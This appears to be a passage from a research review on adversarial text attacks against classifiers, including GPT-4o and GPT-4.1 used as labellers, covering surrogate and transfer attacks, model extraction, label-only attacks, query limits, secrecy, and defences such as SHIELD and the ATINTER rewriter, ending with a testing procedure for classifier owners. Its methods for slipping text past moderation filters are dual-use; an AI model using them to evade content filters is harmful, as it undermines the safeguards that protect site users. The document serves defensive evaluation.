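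4. Train a surrogate to predict a text's group. It now has three fixed labels, however many the target uses.

The attack on a new text then follows a greedy loop like earlier attacks, except that it aims for the group furthest in meaning from the text. This should help when a text is near the boundary between two groups, where a small change can alter the surrogate's label without affecting the target's. The search stops when the surrogate's label changes or when an automatic measure of similarity to the original falls to 0.94.

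The researchers tested the method on emotion and sentiment, not moderation. The table gives the share of texts for which the target's answer changed.

| Texts | Target | One altered text | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, six labels | GPT-4o | 40.8% | 63.7% |
| Emotion, six labels | GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 75.2% |
| Film reviews, five labels | GPT-4o | 32.0% | 56.1% |
| Film reviews, five labels | GPT-4.1 | 50.8% | 80.7% |

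The column for one altered text counts one query per text, but the attacker also used 50 queries to collect training data for the surrogate. These add little per text if there are thousands of texts to alter. To collect that data, however, the attacker needs some way to see the target's labels, which users of a website seldom have before they post.

An attack counts as successful here if it changes the answer, even if the new answer is not wrong. A change from "positive" to "very positive" counts, and a change from "joy" to "happy" would also count by the paper's definition. Some answers may also have changed by chance, as they may have in SEP-Attack's tests on language models.

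Replacing the special surrogate with a Claude model in attacks on the two GPT models lowered average success by about 23 points, from 43.5% to roughly half that. For targets that give several labels, surrogates trained on the same public dataset as the target did about 26 points worse than the surrogate trained on 50 of the target's answers. This is surprising because sharing training data usually helps transfer. It suggests that training on even a few of the target's answers can help more than a close general resemblance to the target.

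Other explanations are possible, however. The search needs scores, which a Claude model may not supply, so Claude could be a poor guide for reasons unrelated to how closely it resembles GPT. A surrogate trained on only 50 texts is also likely to be crude, and the search might have to replace more words to change its label. The altered texts were only about 0.01 less similar to the originals on the automatic measure, but a comparison at equal numbers of changed words would be more convincing.

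For targets that give several labels, the study measures the share of the original labels that disappear. If O is the set of labels before the attack and A the set afterwards, the score for one text is

1 − |O ∩ A| / |O|

where |O ∩ A| is the number of labels in both sets and |O| is the number in the first. With one altered text each, the average score was between 29% and 53%, depending on the target and the dataset.

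A moderation operator would need to know how often an attack removes every label that leads to action, and this score does not show that because it averages over all labels. Suppose a classifier labels a comment "toxic", "obscene" and "insult", and an attack removes the last two of the three labels. The score is 67%, but a website that deletes everything labelled "toxic" still deletes the comment. If another comment had only the label "insult" and lost it, the score would be 100% and the comment would stay up.

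The study also tested a defence in which GPT-4o paraphrased each text before the target classified it. On the emotion texts, this cut the attack's success rate from 40.8% to 21.4% against GPT-4o and from 50.3% to 36.0% against GPT-4.1. The reduction was smaller on film reviews, at 5.5 percentage points for GPT-4o and 6.5 for GPT-4.1. As with the cleaning steps in Rusert's tests, the target classified a version of each text that the surrogate had never processed.

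## How much protection an undisclosed model gives

Keeping a classifier secret forces attackers to prepare their texts on surrogate models, which usually weakens the attack, but security researchers still distrust this protection. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace this distrust back at least to 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs advised that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy obtained it. Only the key, which its users can change, has to stay secret.

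*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning. It allows a defender to keep a small amount of information secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the system. An undisclosed text classifier meets neither condition well. Its owner must train another one to replace it, and the new one may misclassify many of the same texts. An attacker who can query the classifier can also train a surrogate on its answers. A cut-off score for removing posts at least meets the first condition, because the owner can change it immediately.

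*Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) bases its case for secrecy on the point that real attackers have limited skill in reasoning and programming, whereas cryptographers tend to assume an attacker who will find any method that works. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) calls secrecy risky as the main protection, but distinguishes this from using it as one measure among many.

Measurements suggest that keeping a classifier secret makes attacks less effective but doesn't reliably stop them. When the attacker used feedback from the wrong model, the average drop in the classifier's accuracy was a little under half smaller in Rusert's tests, and shrank by much more in Furniturewala and Zubiaga's tests on Llama Guard 2. But in Rusert's news tests, RoBERTa did almost as badly on articles prepared with BERT's feedback as on those prepared with its own. An owner can't know which of these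 cases applies to their classifier without running such tests.

The value of a given reduction also depends on what happens to posts that the filter catches. Suppose an attack gets 80% of posts past a filter when the attacker has the deployed model and 40% with a surrogate. To get eight posts through, the attacker would have to submit ten with the deployed model or twenty with the surrogate, and the filter would catch twelve posts instead of two. If the site only deletes the posts it catches, the attacker loses little more than time. Secrecy is worth much more if the site suspends accounts after a few violations.

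Park and Park argue that secrecy can make a system less safe overall. In their game-theoretic model, hackers choose between searching for flaws in an open system and in a closed one, which takes more effort to examine. Malicious hackers usually gain more from a flaw than well-meaning ones do, so they are more willing to make that effort. With enough hackers, the malicious ones are more likely to be first to find a flaw in the closed system than in the open one. Park and Park accept that secrecy makes attacks harder, but conclude that losing the well-meaning hackers matters more.

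This is a theoretical result without measurements, and it requires that at least some well-meaning hackers can examine the open system at no cost. It also fits ordinary software better than classifiers, because a programmer can often fix a reported bug permanently, while correcting a classifier's answer to one altered text may leave many other wordings that fool it. An owner could still get some of the benefit without publishing the model, because Park and Park's definition of openness includes paying researchers for their findings and promising not to sue them. Secrecy also makes audits and appeals harder, whether or not it hinders attackers.

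### Surrogates trained on the target's answers

A secret model gives less protection if outsiders can copy its behaviour. In model extraction, someone submits many texts to a classifier and trains a surrogate on the answers. Krishna et al. (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, report that a few hundred dollars' worth of queries produced copies that performed only slightly worse than the originals. Even random sequences of words were effective queries on several tasks.

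*Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (He, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) measured how well attacks transfer from such a copy. The targets were BERT classifiers trained for sentiment or topic. The researchers queried each target with texts from other sources, trained another BERT on the answers, and used white-box access to this copy to add misleading typos to new texts. The last two columns below give raw transfer rates, first for targets that returned scores, then for targets that returned only labels.

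| Texts | Queries | Target's errors on unaltered texts | Transfer, scores returned | Transfer, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot reviews | 22,142 | 14.5% | 48.6% | 40.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 520,000 | 4.4% | 35.5% | 21.6% |
| AG News | 112,000 | 5.5% | 47.5% | 33.0% |
| Blog posts | 7,098 | 2.9% | 64.9% | 51.4% |

The queries would have cost between $7 and $520 at the prices Google charged for a comparable service. Using five times as many queries raised the transfer rate by 6 to 12 points on three of the datasets and lowered it slightly on Trustpilot.

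These rates don't show how much the target's answers contributed to transfer, because He and colleagues did not test a surrogate trained without them. Some transfer would have happened anyway, since Yuan and colleagues, using a different attack, found a rate of 39.6% among BERT-family models trained on the same news articles, without extraction. The raw rates may also include texts that the target would have mislabelled without an attack, which matters most on Trustpilot.

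The study gives a rough estimate of how much an owner gains by not disclosing the architecture. On AG News, attacks on the standard version of BERT transferred 47.5% of the time from a copy of the same size and 37.2% from a copy built on the larger version. Attacks on the larger version transferred 59.3% of the time from a matching copy and 42.7% from a smaller one. Using a copy of the wrong size lowered the transfer rate by 10 to 17 percentage points. Attacks from copies built on standard BERT transferred even less often to RoBERTa and XLNet, at 27.7% to 36.4%, but those models may simply be harder to fool.

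### Hiding scores and limiting queries

An owner can make both extraction and direct attacks harder by returning labels without scores. In He and colleagues' tests, this lowered transfer from the extracted copy by 8 to 15 points and left the target's labels unchanged. Adding heavy random noise to the scores reduced transfer more but made the target much less accurate. On AG News, it cut transfer to 20.0%, but the target's accuracy on ordinary texts fell from 94.5% to 76.4%.

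Hiding a classifier's scores hinders direct attacks less than one might expect. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares five label-only attacks with two score-based attacks on BERT with equal query budgets. The label-only attacks all start by replacing words at random until the label flips, so they have the same success rate. They then use the remaining queries to bring the text closer to the original.

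| Texts | Query budget | TextFooler, with scores | TEXTBUGGER, with scores | Label-only attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 50 | 13.7% | 32.6% | 90.7% |
| Short film reviews | 150 | 73.2% | 63.3% | 94.6% |
| AG News | 100 | 16.1% | 23.9% | 78.0% |
| AG News | 300 | 55.9% | 56.8% | 87.7% |

Labels contain less information than scores, so the label-only attacks' advantage must come from the methods. TextFooler uses much of a small query budget to rank words, while the label-only attacks skip the ranking and begin with large changes. The comparison also did not set the same limit for all methods on how much they could change the text.

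On film reviews, many of these successes are probably not valid. In tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o gave the original label to 61% to 66% of the texts that had fooled BERT within 50 queries, compared with 91.5% of the unaltered reviews. Ten volunteers gave the original label to 63% to 70% of texts made with 100 queries. The news results are more credible, because GPT-4o gave the original label to 87.4% of the news texts from the best of the five attacks, close to its 89.4% on unaltered ones. *TextHacker* (2022) reports a label-only attack that did about as well as score-based ones with the same number of queries.

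A query limit works better when very tight. *Learning to Attack* (2020) found low success rates at the smallest limits it tested, including against a Microsoft service. But a limit that protects against altered articles may do little for a comment section, where most texts are short. In the BODEGA tests, Przybyła and colleagues found that good attacks on short propaganda texts needed fewer than 60 queries each.

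Counting queries separately for each text also leaves out what an attacker learns from earlier texts. Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, used the queries from earlier attacks to predict which words to change in later texts, and so needed fewer new queries. A limit on a user's total queries would restrict this learning.

Such a limit would also slow extraction. At 100 posts a day, the high end of outside estimates of what social networks allow, one user would need 71 days to make the 7,098 queries for the blog classifier and about three years to make the 112,000 for the news classifier. But fewer queries might be enough for the news classifier. With a tenth as many, its copy was still 89.1% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the full number. The blog classifier's copy fell to 36.8% accuracy with about 710 queries. He et al. don't give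 transfer rates for these smaller numbers of queries.

Hiding a model's scores and limiting queries only help while the model is secret. Once it is public, anyone can run a copy, read its scores and query it without limit. A query limit also gives no protection against an attack prepared entirely on a surrogate built from other data.

### Changing the classifier

Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *SHIELD*, tried to disrupt the attacker's search by replacing the last layer of a trained classifier with five small predictors. They combined the predictors' outputs using weights that vary with the text and with random noise. An attacker comparing two wordings therefore gets scores from differently weighted combinations, which makes the comparison less reliable.

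The reported relative improvement in accuracy is 15% to 70% over 14 attacks. The gains are often smaller in percentage points. BERT's average accuracy after attack rose from 41% to 51% on hate speech, a relative gain of 24%, and from 65% to 88% on clickbait headlines.

In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) later ran three of the same attacks on BERT with the same collection of film reviews and found almost no benefit. Their figures are 100% minus the attack success rate and the SHIELD figures are accuracies after attack, but the undefended models score about the same in both tests.

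| Attack | SHIELD's developers: undefended | With SHIELD | Gupta and colleagues: undefended | With SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 9% | 26% | 10.7% | 12.1% |
| DeepWordBug | 20% | 42% | 22.3% | 18.7% |
| PWWS | 19% | 35% | 18.7% | 18.2% |

SHIELD's developers tuned one setting for each dataset against TextFooler and DeepWordBug and reported their best single model. This may explain part of the difference, and an owner considering SHIELD should retest it on their own model.

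In principle, a randomised defence can still work after disclosure. Carlini and colleagues accept random choices as a legitimate secret if the system makes them afresh each time and the defence still works when the attacker knows how they are made. It is less clear whether SHIELD would still work. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) found that a randomised model misled an attacker's probing but was vulnerable to repeated probing. Le, Park and Lee argue that repeating a query would reveal nothing new about SHIELD, but the 14 attacks they tested were existing ones that had not been adapted to it.

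They also state that SHIELD targets direct attacks rather than transfer. A transfer attack doesn't search on the target, so the target's inconsistent scores can't misdirect the search. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) describes a related failure. A defence had made a model's internal signals useless for guiding an attack, but adversarial examples from a different model were more effective against it than examples computed on the model itself.

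Simply combining models did not help in the SHIELD study. A single recurrent network averaged 27% accuracy across three attacks, and a plain ensemble of five such networks averaged 24%.

Adversarial training adds attacked texts, with their correct labels, to the training data. This changes what the classifier has learned, so the protection can remain when the model becomes public, though an attacker with the weights may find new weaknesses. The benefit varies a lot. In the SHIELD study, adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy after attack by 9 to 31 points on hate speech but by at most 5 points on film reviews. Gupta and colleagues also found little benefit on film reviews, and BERT did worse against DeepWordBug after the training than before. SEP-Attack still succeeded against an adversarially trained BERT on most long film reviews.

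The owner can also clean up the text before classifying it. In the SHIELD study, BERT's average was 31% both with and without a spelling corrector. In Rusert's tests, cleaning steps helped mainly when the attacker did not know about them.

### A rewriter that also works for other classifiers

Gupta and colleagues took cleaning further with ATINTER, a language model that rewrites each incoming text before it reaches the classifier. They trained it on short film reviews that TextFooler had altered while attacking a BERT classifier, including partly altered versions produced during TextFooler's search. They trained it to restore the original of each altered review and to leave unaltered reviews unchanged.

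The same rewriter was then placed, without retraining, in front of three other classifiers for the same task. "Resistance" in the table is 100% minus TextFooler's success rate.

| Classifier | Resistance without ATINTER | Resistance with ATINTER | Loss of accuracy on unaltered reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (used in training) | 4.8% | 24.0% | 0.4 points |
| RoBERTa | 5.0% | 25.1% | 0.4 points |
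| DistilBERT | 2.9% | 17.8% | 0.5 points |
| ALBERT | 4.2% | 19.0% | 0.7 points |

Average resistance across the three new classifiers rose about fivefold, from 4.0% to 20.6%. The paper reports this as a 16.6% gain, but it is a gain of 16.6 percentage points. TextFooler still succeeded about four times out of five.

The result shows that defences, like attacks, can transfer between models. Gupta and colleagues suggest that attacks on different classifiers make similar changes to texts from the same dataset, so a rewriter trained to undo the changes for one model can undo many of them for another. A classifier's owner could therefore benefit from a rewriter trained on someone else's classifier without revealing their own.

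Transfer to other kinds of text and attack was less consistent. The film-review rewriter raised resistance by 12.6 points on news but by only 1.7 on judging whether one sentence follows from another. With BERT on the original task, it raised resistance by 7 to 10 points against three attacks it had not been trained on, but by almost nothing against BAE.

TextFooler averaged 137 queries per text with the rewriter and 95 without it, so it was apparently searching against the rewriter and classifier together. If so, the gain did not depend on hiding either of them. But nobody tried an attack designed to defeat the rewriter, and Gupta and colleagues advise anyone who wants to use it to check whether one would work. They also propose a single rewriter for many tasks and classifiers, which would take fewer resources to run. But if many websites used the same public rewriter, an attacker could put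 a copy in front of a surrogate and prepare texts that survive it.

### How an owner should test a classifier

The owner of a classifier needs to test it against both direct and transfer attacks, because direct attacks alone don't measure the protection that secrecy provides, and relying only on transfer results means assuming the model will stay secret.

1. Measure errors on unaltered texts, separately for harmful and harmless ones. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for automated decisions, found that identical requests can get different answers, so the owner should also submit some texts more than once.
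2. Attack the deployed system with several methods, using its own scores and parameters. Include every cleaning step, and let the testers know about every defence. Carlini and colleagues consider tests by attackers who are unaware of the defence to be of very limited use.
3. Prepare texts on several surrogates and try each set on every model. Include a retrained copy of the target, an ensemble, and a surrogate trained on as many of the target's answers as the site's query limit allows.
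4. Ask people to label a sample of the original and altered texts. In *DecisionRobust*, TextFooler had a higher success rate than DeepWordBug on one group of texts, but a much lower one after the benchmark excluded texts whose correct label had changed.

The third step produces a matrix like those in Rusert's study, with a row for each feedback classifier and a column for each target. The accuracies in this shortened example are invented.

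| Source of the changes | Owner's model | Public model A | Public model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 90% | 91% |
| Random edits | 87% | 85% | 86% |
| Feedback from the owner's model | 12% | 48% | 52% |
| Feedback from model A | 58% | 9% | 50% |
| Feedback from model B | 80% | 78% | 11% |

In the worst case for the owner, accuracy drops 80 points to 12%. An outsider who uses model A causes a drop of 34 points, of which random edits alone would cause about 5. Texts prepared on model B leave the owner's model at 80% accuracy, but the other columns are needed to interpret this figure. They show that the same texts hardly affect model A either, so model B is probably a poor surrogate in general, and the last row is little evidence of how robust the owner's model is.

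The owner should report the result for each surrogate separately, because an average of 69% for the two public models would hide what an attacker could do with model A. If an attack using one of the surrogates does more damage than the direct attack, which can happen when a defence interferes with the search, that result is the worst case.

In this example, the owner's model is 46 points more accurate on attacks built with the best outside surrogate than on attacks built with its own feedback. The owner could lose those 46 points if the model leaks or someone copies it closely enough.
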